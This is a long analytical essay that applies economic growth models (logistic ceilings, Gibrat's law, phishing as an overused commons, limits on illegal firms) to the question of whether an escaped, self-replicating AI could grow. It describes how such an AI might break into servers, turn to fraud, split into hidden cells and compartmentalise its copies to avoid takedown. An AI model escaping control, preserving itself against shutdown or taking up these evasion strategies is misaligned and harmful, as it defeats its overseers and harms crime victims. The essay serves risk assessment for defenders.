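The main criticism of the snowball argument is that Arthur's model is about technologies that start out equal, as newcomers competing to replace an old one. A rogue AI would be a late entrant facing an established majority. In the example with A and B, a technology with one adopter would be 19,998 points behind one with 10,000, so a personal preference worth 10 points would make no difference.

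The same is true of the urns. Suppose Pólya's urn starts with one rogue ball and 10,000 majority balls. The rogue's expected share stays at 1 in 10,001 however long the drawing continues. In *A Diagnostic for Lock-in*, Kattuman and Lewis (2007) measure the strength of feedback by the number of balls added after each draw. By their formula, the rogue has practically no chance of ending up with more than half if each draw adds one ball, and a chance of about 1 in 14,000 if each draw adds 10,000. Stronger feedback makes the rogue more likely to win everything, but its expected share doesn't change because it is also more likely to end up with almost nothing.

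When each new customer copies the majority of three different earlier customers, the newcomer does even worse. A majority takes two of the three, so a firm with only one customer never makes another sale.

Bad luck can erase a four-to-one lead, though it will almost never erase a lead of 10,000 to one. In Hand's simulation of competition among three types of nuclear reactor, the favourite started with four balls and its rivals with one each. After 30 draws, the favourite was ahead in nine of ten runs and behind both rivals in the other.

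An incumbent may also have more reason to invest than a challenger. *The Role of Competitive Amplification in Explaining Sustained Performance Heterogeneity* (Wibbens, 2021) models two firms that compete by building up either plants and staff, which can serve only so many customers, or patents and technology, which can serve any number. The firm that is behind tends to catch up when they compete on plants and staff, but when they compete on technology, the leader often has more to gain from further investment, and the other firm may do best to give up. An AI's skills are more like technology. But Wibbens warns that if a leader becomes complacent, the same forces can help a competitor overtake it.

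Arthur estimates that a new product often has to be two or three times better in price, speed or convenience to dislodge one that has locked in its market. An escaped copy is no more capable than the original, so it would have to get that advantage some other way, perhaps by breaking rules that its competitors have to follow.

#### When a new market would restore the argument

A lead can lose its value when the technology changes. In 1979, CP/M was the established operating system for personal computers. In 1980, Microsoft agreed to supply DOS for IBM's upcoming PC, and DOS overtook CP/M as the PC spread.

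A rogue AI would have a better chance in a market that was still empty. Suppose the rogue has 1 unit of resources, the majority has 10,000, and the rogue is one of a hundred equally good sellers entering a new winner-take-all market. It would have a 1% chance of winning, although it has only 0.01% of the world's resources. If the prize were worth 10 units, a thousandth of what the majority owns, winning would increase the rogue's resources from 1 unit to 11.

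This works only if the majority can't use its existing advantages in the new market, and often it can. DOS had IBM's support, and Microsoft later used its base of 60 million DOS users to launch Windows. The rogue would also have to enter before the majority filled the market, which leaves little time if thousands of firms have AI systems looking for the same openings.

A rogue AI may have better prospects in trades that the law-abiding majority avoids, such as fraud and extortion. Its competitors there would be criminals, who have far fewer resources than the majority as a whole, and it might be able to do something that none of them can.

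#### Network effects without customers

Many network effects depend on attracting outsiders, which is hard for an outlaw. If customers expect the authorities to shut a seller down, they will expect its network to stay small and won't pay much to join. Software developers have similar reasons not to write programs for its network. A rogue AI could pose as an ordinary company, but the more customers it had, the more people might discover what it was.

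A rogue AI could also use other people's networks. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with small networks or weak reputations tend to want their products to work with those of larger rivals, while the larger firms tend to resist. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software written for IBM machines. A rogue AI can already use email, rented servers and cryptocurrencies that other people set up. But when products are compatible, every firm benefits from the same combined network. Access to these networks would help a rogue AI operate, but wouldn't give it an advantage that grew with its own size.

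A rogue AI would therefore benefit most from network effects among its own copies, which can share skills and tools without persuading any outsider to join. The majority's AI systems can share too, but rival companies keep their best methods secret from each other, and privacy rules and contracts further limit sharing. If a rogue AI's copies shared everything, they could form the larger network in some narrow trade, even though the majority had far more copies in total.

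## The case that growth would level off

Even a rogue AI with an advantage over its competitors could run out of resources to gain. The world has only so many poorly protected servers, and strangers will pay an anonymous seller for only so much work. The AI's resources might therefore double week after week while it was small, then grow more slowly and level off when its gains merely replaced its losses.

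### Growth into a finite pool

Suppose 1,000 servers are both easy to break into and powerful enough to run a copy of the AI. Each copy tries these servers at random. At first nearly every server it tries is free. Once the copies occupy 400 of them, four attempts in ten land on a server the group already holds, so each copy gains new servers at 60% of its original rate. If R is the number of occupied servers, K the size of the pool and r the growth rate while nearly all of it is free, then

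dR/dt = rR(1 − R/K)

This is the logistic equation, which Pierre François Verhulst published in 1838. The bracket is the share of the pool that is still free. It is close to 1 for a small actor, so growth is almost exponential at first, and it reaches 0 when R equals K. The growth exponent φ starts near 1, falls to 0.5 when the actor has filled a third of the pool, and reaches 0 when it has filled half. Beyond that, the actor gains fewer servers each week as it grows.

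*The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) gives the solution of the logistic equation as R = KR₀e^(rt)/(K − R₀ + R₀e^(rt)), which becomes ordinary exponential growth as the ceiling K becomes arbitrarily large. For an actor that starts with one copy, doubles weekly at first and has a ceiling of 1,000 copies, the formula simplifies to 1,000 × 2^t/(999 + 2^t), with t in weeks.

| Week | Copies with no ceiling | Copies with a ceiling of 1,000 |
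|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

Takedowns lower the ceiling further. If defenders clear a fraction μ of the occupied servers each week but leave them vulnerable, the ceiling falls to K(1 − μ/r). Weekly doubling corresponds to an r of about 0.69, so clearing 10% of occupied servers a week would lower the ceiling from 1,000 to about 856. Clearing 35% would roughly halve it, and clearing 69% would prevent growth.

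### Estimating the ceiling from early growth

In week 5, the actor has 31 copies if its ceiling is 1,000 and 32 if its ceiling is a million, so defenders who miscounted by a single copy could not tell the two cases apart.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why this problem affects S-shaped curves in general. Early data reveal much about the growth rate and very little about the ceiling, and after the midpoint the reverse is true. In one example, growth is exactly exponential until it reaches half the ceiling, so even perfect measurements up to that point couldn't show where the ceiling was. The paper also describes two simulated epidemics, each in a population split into a susceptible 10% and a remaining 90%. They differed in immunity levels and incubation periods, yet their curves matched for 18 days before diverging sharply. Similarly, if a rogue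 AI first spread through a small class of badly protected servers, its early growth would not indicate whether its methods worked on the rest.

Estimates of the ceiling made too early also tend to be too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that estimates made before the midpoint tend towards twice the current level, even when the true ceiling is far higher. They suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think resistance to growth builds up very quickly. *Forecasting* (2020) describes the same bias, in which a fitted logistic curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. In July 2020, for example, one such forecast put total COVID-19 infections worldwide at 14.12 million, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

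Defenders who fitted a growth curve to data from a rogue AI's first weeks would therefore probably underestimate how much more it could grow. They would get a better estimate from independent evidence, such as a count of the servers it could use.

### What could set the ceiling

An actor that can tell easy targets from hard ones will take the easy ones first. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 servers take an hour's work each to break into, 300 take ten hours and 600 take a hundred hours. The first 100 servers take 100 hours in total, the next 300 take 3,000 and the last 600 take 60,000. If a server is worth more than ten hours' work but less than a hundred, the actor stops at 400, even though 600 remain.

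Competition can limit growth even when no resource runs out. The copy in the monthly budget earned $1,800 from online jobs and spent $1,500. Suppose each copy doing these jobs lowers every seller's monthly revenue by $1, because clients have more sellers to choose from. At 300 copies, each copy earns only $1,500 and makes no profit. If the copies spend all their profit on starting more copies at $1,500 each, their growth is again logistic, with r = 20% a month and K = 300.

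Other people's agents count towards the 300, so if other people already run 200 in the same trade, the rogue has room for 100. A large company that could run a copy for $1,300 a month would be a greater threat, because it could keep expanding until monthly revenue per copy fell to $1,300. At that point, each of the rogue's copies would lose $200 a month.

Buying on a large scale can also push up prices. Renting one processor doesn't affect the market price, but a rogue AI might have to rely on the few hosting companies that don't vet their customers. If it rents 100 processors from them at $1.50 an hour, and renting ten more raises the price of all 110 to $1.60, its hourly bill goes from $150 to $176. Each extra processor therefore adds $2.60 an hour, which is more than the roughly $1.92 at which the copy in the budget would start losing money.

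Finally, a larger population is more visible, and defenders respond to what they see. They can fix a software flaw after an attacker has used it, and platforms can block a scam once enough customers complain. Crawley and Tanaka leave both scarcity and this kind of response out of their basic model, but they explain how to add them. Scarcity would make κ, the number of new copies each copy adds after a successful attempt, depend on population size. Visibility would do the same for μ, the fraction of the population lost in each round. Suppose a group would grow by 50% a week without losses, but defenders remove 1% of it a week when it has ten copies, 10% when it has a hundred, and so on in proportion. Growth then stops at 500 copies, where weekly losses reach 50%, however many free servers remain.

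A rogue AI might raise that last kind of ceiling by splitting into groups with no visible connection, so that finding one group wouldn't expose the others. But the groups could then share fewer tools and discoveries.

### Competing for computing power

In July 2026, a commenter in an online discussion applied the argument about rivals to AI. Another participant had predicted that AIs would soon be able to copy and maintain themselves across the internet. The commenter doubted this "for mundane economic reasons", citing Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. Anyone can download its weights, which were released on July 27 (Willison, 2026), but the commenter pointed out that hosting such a model is difficult and expensive without economies of scale, and that the largest models keep getting bigger. A rogue AI needs computing power for everything it does, and would have to compete for it with companies,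 governments and criminals who could put the same processors to profitable use.

The other participant replied that it would be a mistake to assume that capable models won't become much smaller and cheaper. AIs might also write self-spreading malware.

The commenter answered that cheaper models wouldn't solve the problem, because success depends on how a model compares with its competitors. Someone with sole access to GPT-3 in 2011 could probably have become a millionaire, but anyone who built a business on it in 2026 would lose to people with the same idea and a better model. Likewise, a small model on its own would be competing with huge ones funded by national governments.

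This reasoning is persuasive for trades in which customers can choose the best seller, but weaker for theft. A server with an unrepaired flaw is open to any model good enough to exploit it, even if much better models exist. However, a defender could use one of those better models to find and repair the flaw first.

The reply about falling costs also has some support. Air and colleagues observe that each generation of models brings self-replication closer to cheap, widely available hardware, where containment would be much harder. As smaller models improve, more machines can host a useful copy, but competition could still reduce each copy's income. If the inference cost in the monthly budget halved, from $1,080 to $540, the trade could support 840 copies instead of 300. Rivals could use the same cheap model, though, and once 840 copies had entered, none would make a profit.

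A rogue AI could keep its margins if it knew something its rivals didn't. Xu and Shulman attribute this advantage to an AI that escapes with its developer's know-how, but the advantage might not last long. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that in July the best freely downloadable models were only a few months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is three months, an actor that doubled its resources every week could grow several thousandfold before its knowledge became common, while one that grew by 20% a month would grow by only about 70%.

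### Phishing as an overused commons

Phishing means sending messages that imitate a bank or another company to trick people into revealing their passwords. It needs little skill or equipment, and newspapers used to describe it as easy money. Herley and Florêncio (2008) argued in *A Profitless Endeavor* that it pays badly for these very reasons. They compared it to an overused commons, such as a fishing ground open to anyone.

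In their model, phishers draw on a pool of X dollars belonging to people they could fool. Without phishing, the pool grows at a speed f(X), which falls to zero as the pool reaches its limit. Phishers remove H dollars per period. Each theft may take more than its own value out of the pool, because victims become more careful with the rest of their money, so the model multiplies H by a factor m of at least 1:

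dX/dt = f(X) − mH

The pool is stable when H = f(X)/m. More effort leaves a smaller pool, so as phishers' total effort, E, increases, the amount they can steal year after year first rises and then falls. If they phished everyone every day, they would have nothing left to steal.

A single gang that controlled phishing would limit its effort to avoid depleting the pool, but independent phishers have no reason to. Each compares the average return (H/E) with the cost of an hour's work (a), which includes what the phisher could earn elsewhere. As long as the return is higher, newcomers arrive and existing phishers work longer hours. This expansion stops when H/E equals a, where total takings equal total costs.

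Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first hour of phishing each day brings in $40 and that the average return per hour falls steadily as hours are added, reaching zero at 1,000 hours a day.

| | Hours per day | Stolen | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gang, $10 an hour | 375 | $9,375 | $3,750 | $5,625 |
| Open to all, $10 an hour | 750 | $7,500 | $7,500 | $0 |
| Open to all, $5 an hour | 875 | $4,375 | $4,375 | $0 |

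The last row shows the effect of a better tool. The first phishers to use it profit, but as others adopt it, total effort rises and everyone ends up with less. In Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, Herley says automation reduces returns in the same way, by lowering the barrier to entry.

Cheaper tools reduce the total amount stolen only if phishing is already past its peak, the level of effort that brings in the most money. If an hour of work in the example cost $30, phishers would stop after 250 hours and steal $7,500. If a tool cut the cost to $20, they would work 500 hours and steal $10,000. Herley and Florêncio think that real phishing had passed the peak by 2008, citing an estimate that 66% of the population had already received phishing emails. A rogue AI that opened up a new kind of crime might start well before the peak.

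Herley and Florêncio also estimated how much phishing earned. Two measurements suggested that 0.37% of web users typed a password into a phishing site each year. Assuming that half of them lost money, and that each lost $200, the median in a survey, 165 million American users lost $61 million a year. That was about a fiftieth of the figure from the survey firm Gartner. Another study had counted 113,000 participants in an underground market, and $61 million divided among them would be about $540 each. Herley and Florêncio warn that their total could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

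Low average earnings don't rule out a few large ones. *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* (Schneier on Security, 2012) quotes an essay that extends the argument to cybercrime generally and says that a few criminals do well while most struggle for small profits. A rogue AI could be among the few if its costs were lower than its rivals'. On a security mailing list, Moriarty (2009) had made a similar point about human phishers, noting that less than the American minimum wage can be a good living in many developing countries. The copy in the monthly budget costs about $2 an hour to run, so it could keep working after most human criminals had given up.

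In the example, a rogue that could work for $5 an hour while everyone else needed $10 could do all 750 hours itself and make a profit of $3,750 a day. Human phishers would come back if it reduced its hours enough for the average return to rise above $10 an hour. The profit would disappear once other criminals ran equally cheap AI agents.

How quickly competitors erode unusual profits depends on how soon they learn of them and what keeps them away. Herley and Florêncio cite English privateers who raided Spanish and French ships between 1625 and 1630. Danger and poor information about Spain's treasure kept competitors out at first, but the unusual profits were gone within four years. After news of Klondike gold reached Seattle in July 1897, more than 100,000 people set out within six months, and by the summer of 1899 they had taken most of the gold. AI agents could enter a profitable trade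 much faster than prospectors could travel to the Klondike.

Even when a trade is no longer profitable, experienced people can still make money by selling to newcomers. Herley and Florêncio suggest that experienced phishers do this by renting newcomers servers or email tools for more than the newcomers will ever steal. A rogue AI could do the same, as long as enough people still believed the trade offered easy money.

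### When a ceiling would be low enough

How much a ceiling protects people depends on how much harm the AI can do below it. Suppose the rogue AI in the first example, which has a ceiling of 1,000 copies, becomes dangerous at 100. The ceiling delays it from reaching that size by about a day. If it becomes dangerous at 900, the delay is a little over three weeks. The ceiling prevents the AI from becoming dangerous only if it needs 1,000 copies or more to do so.

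Nobody knows how large a rogue AI would have to grow to be dangerous, but about a thousand agents can already do real damage. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) attributes the Hugging Face attack to a 1,200-agent operation. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. Those agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so they didn't have to pay for computing power. A rogue AI would have to find or pay for that much itself, and it might not be able to if its growth leveled off at a small size.

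A ceiling may also apply to only one method. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic curve only to American oil from the traditional extraction method. The fit is excellent, with a midpoint in June 1976 and an uncertainty of only 2.8% in the final total. Yet Sandberg and colleagues note that world production was still rising in 2021, after decades of forecasts that it was about to fall. Newer methods, such as fracking, had opened up deposits older methods couldn't reach.

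A rogue AI's growth could come in steps. It might use up one type of software flaw, stay the same size for months, and start growing again when it found another. If it worked in ten separate trades that could each support 300 copies, its ceiling would be 3,000 copies. Defenders who saw it stall in the first trade might wrongly conclude that they had contained it.

The ceiling can also rise without the rogue AI discovering anything. If the number of machines able to run a capable model doubled every year, a rogue AI already using every machine it could get could double every year too. Its share of the world's resources would stay the same if everyone else's resources also doubled, but its number of copies would eventually pass any fixed threshold. Better defences could lower the ceiling again, or raise the number of copies needed to do serious harm.

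## The case that growth is proportional to size and mostly luck

A rogue AI's percentage growth rate might not depend on its size. A thousand copies might grow by the same percentage a month as ten, with good and bad months coming at random. Robert Gibrat, a French engineer, proposed this rule for businesses in 1931 to explain why most industries have many small firms and a few enormous ones. Economists have since tested it on millions of firms. Firms are an imperfect stand-in for a rogue AI, but they also reinvest what they earn, compete for customers and sometimes fail.

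### Gibrat's law

If S(t) is a firm's size in period t, the law is

S(t+1) = η(t) × S(t)

Each firm draws a new random value of the multiplier η every period, and the odds are the same for a corner shop as for a steelmaker. A firm that draws 1.2 grows by 20%, and one that draws 0.9 shrinks by 10%.

Taken literally, Gibrat's law implies exponential growth on average, though people sometimes read it to mean that growth levels off as firms get bigger. If η averages 1.05, a firm's expected size rises by 5% every period without limit, so the growth exponent φ is 1. Logistic growth would require the average multiplier to fall as the firm grew, which the law rules out.

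Because the multipliers compound, the logarithm of a firm's size is a sum of random steps. *Stochastic equations and cities* (2023) explains that sizes then follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) whose variance keeps growing with time. Firms that started identical would drift further apart in size. To get a stable distribution, a model needs added friction, such as a minimum size below which no firm can fall.

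### The average actor and the typical one

Suppose a rogue AI's resources rise by 60% or fall by 50% each month, with equal odds. On average, they grow by 5% a month. But a good month and a bad month together multiply them by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, in either order. A typical actor has about as many good months as bad ones, so it loses 20% every two months. The table shows results for actors that start with 1 unit.

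| Months | Average size | Typical size | Chance of being larger than at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 12 | 1.80 | 0.26 | 19% |
| 24 | 3.23 | 0.07 | 15% |
| 60 | 18.7 | 0.001 | 8% |

A few big winners pull up the average. After two years, the luckiest 3% of actors hold about four-fifths of everything the group owns.

One rogue AI facing these odds would most likely dwindle to nothing. A thousand with independent luck would together own about 3,200 units after two years, and about 32 of them would hold most of that. So the number of separate escapes would matter a great deal, even if each escaped AI had poor prospects.

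In this example, the majority starts with 10,000 units and grows by a steady 5% a month, because the luck of its many members averages out. The ratio of the rogue's resources to the majority's stays at 1 to 10,000 on average. The rogue therefore has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever catching up, since a higher chance would raise the average ratio. With a thousand independent rogues, the chance that any of them ever catches up is at most 1 in 10.

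An actor can improve its typical result by spreading its resources across several ventures. Suppose it divides them equally each month among four ventures, each with the same odds as before but with independent luck. The average gain is still 5% a month, but the typical path now rises by about 1% a month instead of falling by 11%. If only large actors can run several ventures at once, their growth will be steadier and will therefore compound better. The strict form of Gibrat's law excludes this benefit of size because it assumes that every firm has the same spread of outcomes as well as the same average.

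Large firms grow more steadily than small ones. *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies* (1996) examined all publicly traded American manufacturers between 1975 and 1991 and found that the spread of annual growth rates narrowed as sales rose. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud, 2024) estimates that the spread is proportional to size raised to the power −0.2, so a firm a thousand times larger than another would have about a quarter of the spread. If firms were bundles of equal, independent parts, the power would be −0.5 and the larger firm would have about a thirtieth of the spread.

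Even that makes a large difference in the example above. An actor a thousand times larger, with the same average growth and a quarter of the spread, would typically gain 4% a month while the small one lost 11%.

### Tests on real firms

In 1962 the economist Edwin Mansfield tested the law on nearly all the firms in three American industries: steel, oil refining and tyres. He compared large and small firms over periods of about ten years between 1916 and 1957, and found that small firms were more likely to close. According to *Gibrat's Law*, by Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik, the law failed in seven cases out of ten when he counted a closure as a 100% loss, and in four when he looked only at survivors.

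Leaving out the firms that closed causes survivorship bias, which can make small actors appear to grow faster than they do. Suppose 100 small actors and 100 large ones each have an equal chance every month of growing 60% or shrinking 50%. After two months, 25 in each group have 2.56 times what they started with, 50 have 0.8 times and 25 have a quarter. The small actors that are down to a quarter might then be unable to pay for a server and disappear, while the large ones carry on.

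| | Small actors | Large actors |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of survivors | 39% | 10% |
| Average growth, counting closures as zero | 4% | 10% |

A researcher who measured only survivors would conclude that returns diminish with size. Including the closures reverses the result, although both groups faced the same odds throughout.

Reports about AI agents can have the same bias. Truth Terminal's cryptocurrency fortune made the news, while few people hear about an agent that runs out of money in a week. An estimate of a rogue AI's prospects based on famous agents would be much too high.

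Fariñas and Moreno (2000), as summarised by Santarelli and colleagues, studied 1,971 Spanish manufacturers. They found no significant relationship between a firm's size and its expected growth when they took failures into account. Among the firms that survived, larger ones grew more slowly than smaller ones, but larger firms also failed less often, and the two effects cancelled out.

Other economists corrected for closures and still found departures from the law, mainly among small firms. *The Relationship between Firm Growth, Size, and Age* (Evans, 1987) covers 42,339 firms in 100 American manufacturing industries. About a third of the young firms and 15% of the old ones closed between 1976 and 1980. After allowing for these closures, Evans found that growth fell with size in 89% of the industries, though the departures from the law were milder among larger firms. *The Relationship between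 Firm Size and Firm Growth* (Hall, 1987) covers publicly traded manufacturers, which excludes most small businesses. Hall weakly rejected the law for the smaller companies in her sample and accepted it for the larger ones. She also found that a company's growth in one year was largely unrelated to its growth in other years, as one would expect if luck played a large part.

#### Young firms and small firms

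Many of these studies had little information about firms' ages. *Who Creates Jobs?* (Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda, 2013) could separate age from size because it used Census records covering nearly the whole American private sector outside farming. It analyzed more than 70 million observations from 1992 to 2005, each covering one firm in one year.

Small firms' growth advantage shrank sharply when Haltiwanger and colleagues classified each firm by its average size over two years. Before that adjustment, employment in firms with one to four workers rose about 15 percentage points a year faster than in firms with at least 500. Part of that gap came from regression to the mean, which averaging reduces. A firm that temporarily loses staff drops into the small category, then appears to grow quickly when it rehires them.

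Age explained the rest of the gap, because most new firms are small. Among firms of the same age, small ones did not systematically grow faster than large ones. Growth even rose with size up to 500 workers by the researchers' preferred measure, partly because the smallest firms closed so often.

Young firms tended either to grow quickly or to close, a pattern the researchers call "up or out". Within five years, closures had eliminated 40% to 47% of the jobs that a typical group of startups created. If rogue AIs followed the same pattern, defenders would see rapid growth and frequent failure early on. The survivors' growth in their first few months would be a poor guide to their later growth.

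#### What the reviews and size distributions add

The economist John Sutton reviewed the research on Gibrat's law in *Gibrat's Legacy* in 1997. According to Santarelli and colleagues, that review and two others from the 1990s independently concluded that the evidence didn't support the law. Their own survey of about 60 papers is more favourable. They found that the law held for the largest firms and in some industries, particularly services, but not in general.

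In *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, Axtell (2001) used data on about 5.5 million American firms in 1997 and found that the number of firms above a given size was inversely proportional to that size, a pattern known as Zipf's law. For example, about a tenth as many firms had more than 1,000 workers as had more than 100. About a million firms had a single employee, and only six had more than 265,720. Models of random proportional growth can produce Zipf's law if they include the right kind of friction.

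*Heavy Tailed, but not Zipf* (2021) challenges the result. Using confidential Census data, it finds that a lognormal distribution fits American firms better, even among very large ones, and that a combination of a lognormal and another heavy-tailed distribution fits better still. Gibrat's law could still hold, since it produces a lognormal when there is no friction. But a size distribution is weak evidence for any particular growth process, because different processes can produce similar distributions. In *Firm Sizes* (2006), Axtell himself reported that a standard random-growth model fluctuates quite differently from real firms.

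In 2024, Moran and colleagues tested a more realistic version, in which each firm is a collection of units and each unit follows Gibrat's law in its own market. Some firms have many units of similar size, some have many but depend on a few big ones, and some have only a handful. The model explains why large firms are less stable than simple diversification would imply. But it also predicts that large firms' growth rates should follow a bell curve after adjusting for each firm's volatility, and real firms had more extreme years than that. Among publicly traded American companies, sales rose or fell by a factor of more than 150 in about one in a thousand annual changes. Moran and colleagues conclude that economists don't yet understand what drives firm growth.

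Constant returns seem a reasonable first approximation for fairly large, established firms, but a less reliable one for a new, small actor such as an escaped AI. Small firms fail more often, and those that survive tend to grow faster, so assuming they behave like large firms would understate both their risk of failure and the growth of the survivors.

### Luck or a better start

Growth rates could be independent of size without being mostly luck. Two firms of the same size may have very different prospects because one has a better product.

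Pugsley, Sedláček and Sterk (2019), in *The Nature of Firm Growth*, estimated how much of the difference between American firms was already present when they opened. They used records from 1979 to 2012 to follow employment from each firm's first year to age 19. The correlation between first-year employment and later employment (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.55 at age ten and 0.44 at age 19. The correlation weakened as firms aged and then leveled off. It would have kept weakening if luck alone drove growth and each year's luck permanently affected a firm's size.

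The researchers concluded that differences fixed before a firm opens explain over 90% of the variation in firm size in the first year and about 40% after twenty years, with later shocks accounting for the rest. The effects of luck therefore accumulate over time, but early on they matter less than the kind of firm someone started. About 5% of startups are "gazelles", with unusually high growth potential from the outset.

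For rogue AIs, this suggests that copies of one model, which start with the same abilities, would fare differently mostly because of luck, such as which server each one lands on. Different models, though, might have different prospects from the start. In Palisade Research's replication tests, Claude Opus 4 rarely succeeded, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, usually did. A hundred failed escapes by Opus 4 would therefore provide little reassurance about Opus 4.6.

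### How management limits a firm's growth

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), Edith Penrose argued that a firm can expand only as fast as its managers can absorb new ones. Newcomers can learn how a team works only by working with it, and the experienced managers who help them have less time to plan the next expansion. If every four experienced managers can absorb one newcomer a year, the management team can grow by 25% a year, whether it starts with eight people or 800. A firm that hires faster than that becomes less efficient for a while.

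Penrose's limit caps how fast a firm can grow, but not how large it can become. The cap is the same percentage rate for every firm, so it is compatible with Gibrat's law.

Robert Lucas described a limit that does depend on size in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (1978). A manager has a limited span of control, because each extra employee leaves less attention for the others. In a simple version of his model, a manager with talent x and n employees produces

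output = x × n^γ

where γ is less than 1. If γ is 0.8, doubling the staff raises output by only 74%. The most talented managers end up running the largest firms, and small differences in talent have large effects. At the same wage and with the same γ, a manager who is 10% more talented will choose to employ 61% more people.

### Why illegal enterprises stay small

A rogue AI would also face limits that ordinary firms don't. In the mid-1970s, Peter Reuter and Jonathan Rubinstein studied bookmaking, loansharking and the "numbers" (an illegal lottery) in New York. They found many small, often short-lived businesses that competed with each other, although officials believed that organised crime controlled these trades. One group tried to fix prices in sports betting and failed because it couldn't find and coerce all the other bookmakers its customers could use.

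Reuter (1983), in *Organization of Illegal Markets*, argued that illegality itself keeps businesses small. Courts don't enforce their contracts, the police can seize their assets, and everyone involved risks prison. The greatest danger comes from employees, because everyone in the trade knows that police will usually let a junior member go free in exchange for useful information about someone more senior.

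A sensible boss therefore lets few people know much. A heroin wholesaler, in Reuter's account, might use go-betweens to hire the people who dilute the drug, so that most of them never learn who the boss is. Bosses also buy loyalty with high wages, enforce it with threats or hire relatives. But high wages raise costs, workers who fear punishment want extra pay for the risk, and a boss has a limited number of relatives. Each additional worker at a site might also inform on everyone else there, so wages may have to rise for the whole group, and doubling the workforce can then more than double the wage bill.

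The National Institute of Justice's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985) gives a fuller version of the argument. It adds that an illegal business struggles to borrow because it can't show lenders audited accounts, and that it can't advertise or build a trusted brand. But Reuter argues only that an illegal business will be smaller than a legal one in the same trade, without saying how small it must be, and some ransomware gangs have employed dozens of people.

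Later evidence casts some doubt on the idea that size leads to arrest. In *Is small beautiful?*, Bouchard and Ouellet (2011) studied 112 imprisoned men who had dealt drugs in the three years before prison, and measured how long each lasted before being caught. They found no relationship between how long a dealer lasted and the size of his organisation. Dealers with a larger core network of criminal contacts lasted longer, and cocaine dealers were at greater risk than cannabis dealers.

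This sample has its own selection problem, because it includes only dealers who went to prison. If small organisations were much better at avoiding prison altogether, the study would miss most of their successes. It still gives reason to doubt that each extra member raises the risk by the same amount. Some contacts may inform on a dealer, but others may warn him or find him a safer supplier.

### Which limits would bind copies of one AI

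Penrose's limit looks the easiest for a rogue AI to escape, since a new copy starts with the original's abilities and can read the other copies' notes.

A new copy of the AI still has to catch up on recent events, such as which accounts a bank has frozen and which servers the other copies have abandoned. The faster the group expands, the more of these details change while the new copy is reading. Copying also can't spread a skill that none of the copies has. If none of them has ever laundered money, a thousand copies have no experienced colleague to learn from, although they can try many approaches at once.

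Lucas's limit would weaken too. In his model, returns diminish because the firm adds workers while still having only one manager. A rogue AI can copy the manager as well, so two identical teams, each with its own manager, could produce twice as much as one. That would make returns constant, though not increasing, provided there was enough work for both teams.

Two teams also need to avoid bidding for the same job or breaking into the same server, and researchers have begun to measure the overhead of coordination among AI agents. Identical copies can often guess what the others would do, but copies with the same information also tend to pick the same target. If their shared reasoning contains a mistake, all of them may miss it.

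#### Informers and captured copies

The main argument for exempting copies from Reuter's limits is that they could be loyal to the group. If every copy cares only about the group's success, none has a reason to inform in return for its own survival, and a copy might even delete itself to protect the others. Human gangs spend heavily on loyalty, but a group of such copies wouldn't need to pay extra wages for risk or threaten anyone.

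That assumes the copies share a goal and aren't just similar. A model whose goal is to keep itself running might produce a thousand copies that each put their own survival first. Copies that learn from different experiences could also develop different goals. If police found an offer that persuaded one copy to cooperate, the same offer would probably work on many others.

A captured copy's loyalty matters less than a human suspect's silence if investigators can get the information without the copy's help. The server may contain passwords, messages and the locations of other copies, and investigators can restart the AI from the same point as often as they like and question it differently each time. Encryption would help the rogue, but a running copy needs access to its own keys. Like the heroin wholesaler, the rogue would probably be best protected by letting each copy know as little as possible,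 but the copies would then share fewer discoveries.

Identical copies also have identical weaknesses. A hosting company that learns to recognise one copy's behaviour may be able to recognise every copy, whereas a police force that catches one bookmaker still has to find the next. These shared weaknesses undermine the benefit of spreading bets. In the earlier example, four ventures with independent luck turned a typical loss of 11% a month into a gain of 1%. If one software update could ruin all four at once, the typical loss would go back to 11%. A rogue AI could try to vary its copies' methods or run several different models, but it would then be less like a team of identical members.

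#### Dealing with outsiders

Even if a rogue AI's copies can trust each other, they may still be unable to trust outsiders. The AI can't sue a customer who refuses to pay or a money launderer who keeps the money. If it hires people to collect parcels or sign leases, they can inform on it, just as a bookmaker's staff can. Reuter expected the threat of seizure to affect trades with high fixed costs the most, and an AI that owned data-centre processors would be in such a trade. It could reduce that risk by renting them, but it would then depend on the hosting company.

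A participant in one online debate argued that rogue AIs could avoid being shut down by operating as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with enough labour to work out its own security. Insurgent groups and hacker networks have survived for years in a similar way.

But each cell has to hold at least one working copy of the model, which can take a lot of hardware. A rough estimate in the same debate was that a ten-terabyte model might have to be split across 20 machines with eight high-end processors each, so a hundred cells would need 16,000 processors. A smaller model could hide on far less hardware but would have fewer skills for supporting itself. Even the participant who proposed the cells didn't predict that rogue AIs would get 5% of the world's AI processors. The participant thought rogue AIs might be very hard to eliminate, but that other people could shut them out of most of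 the supply, and that their position would get worse as manufacturers and governments took more care over where new processors went.

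## The case for a threshold: shrinking when small, growing when large

A rogue AI could see increasing returns at one size and diminishing returns at another. A handful of copies might be too weak to replace the ones defenders remove, while a thousand working together might grow quickly until they ran short of servers. In that case, a small rogue AI would die out unless something first carried it past a minimum size.

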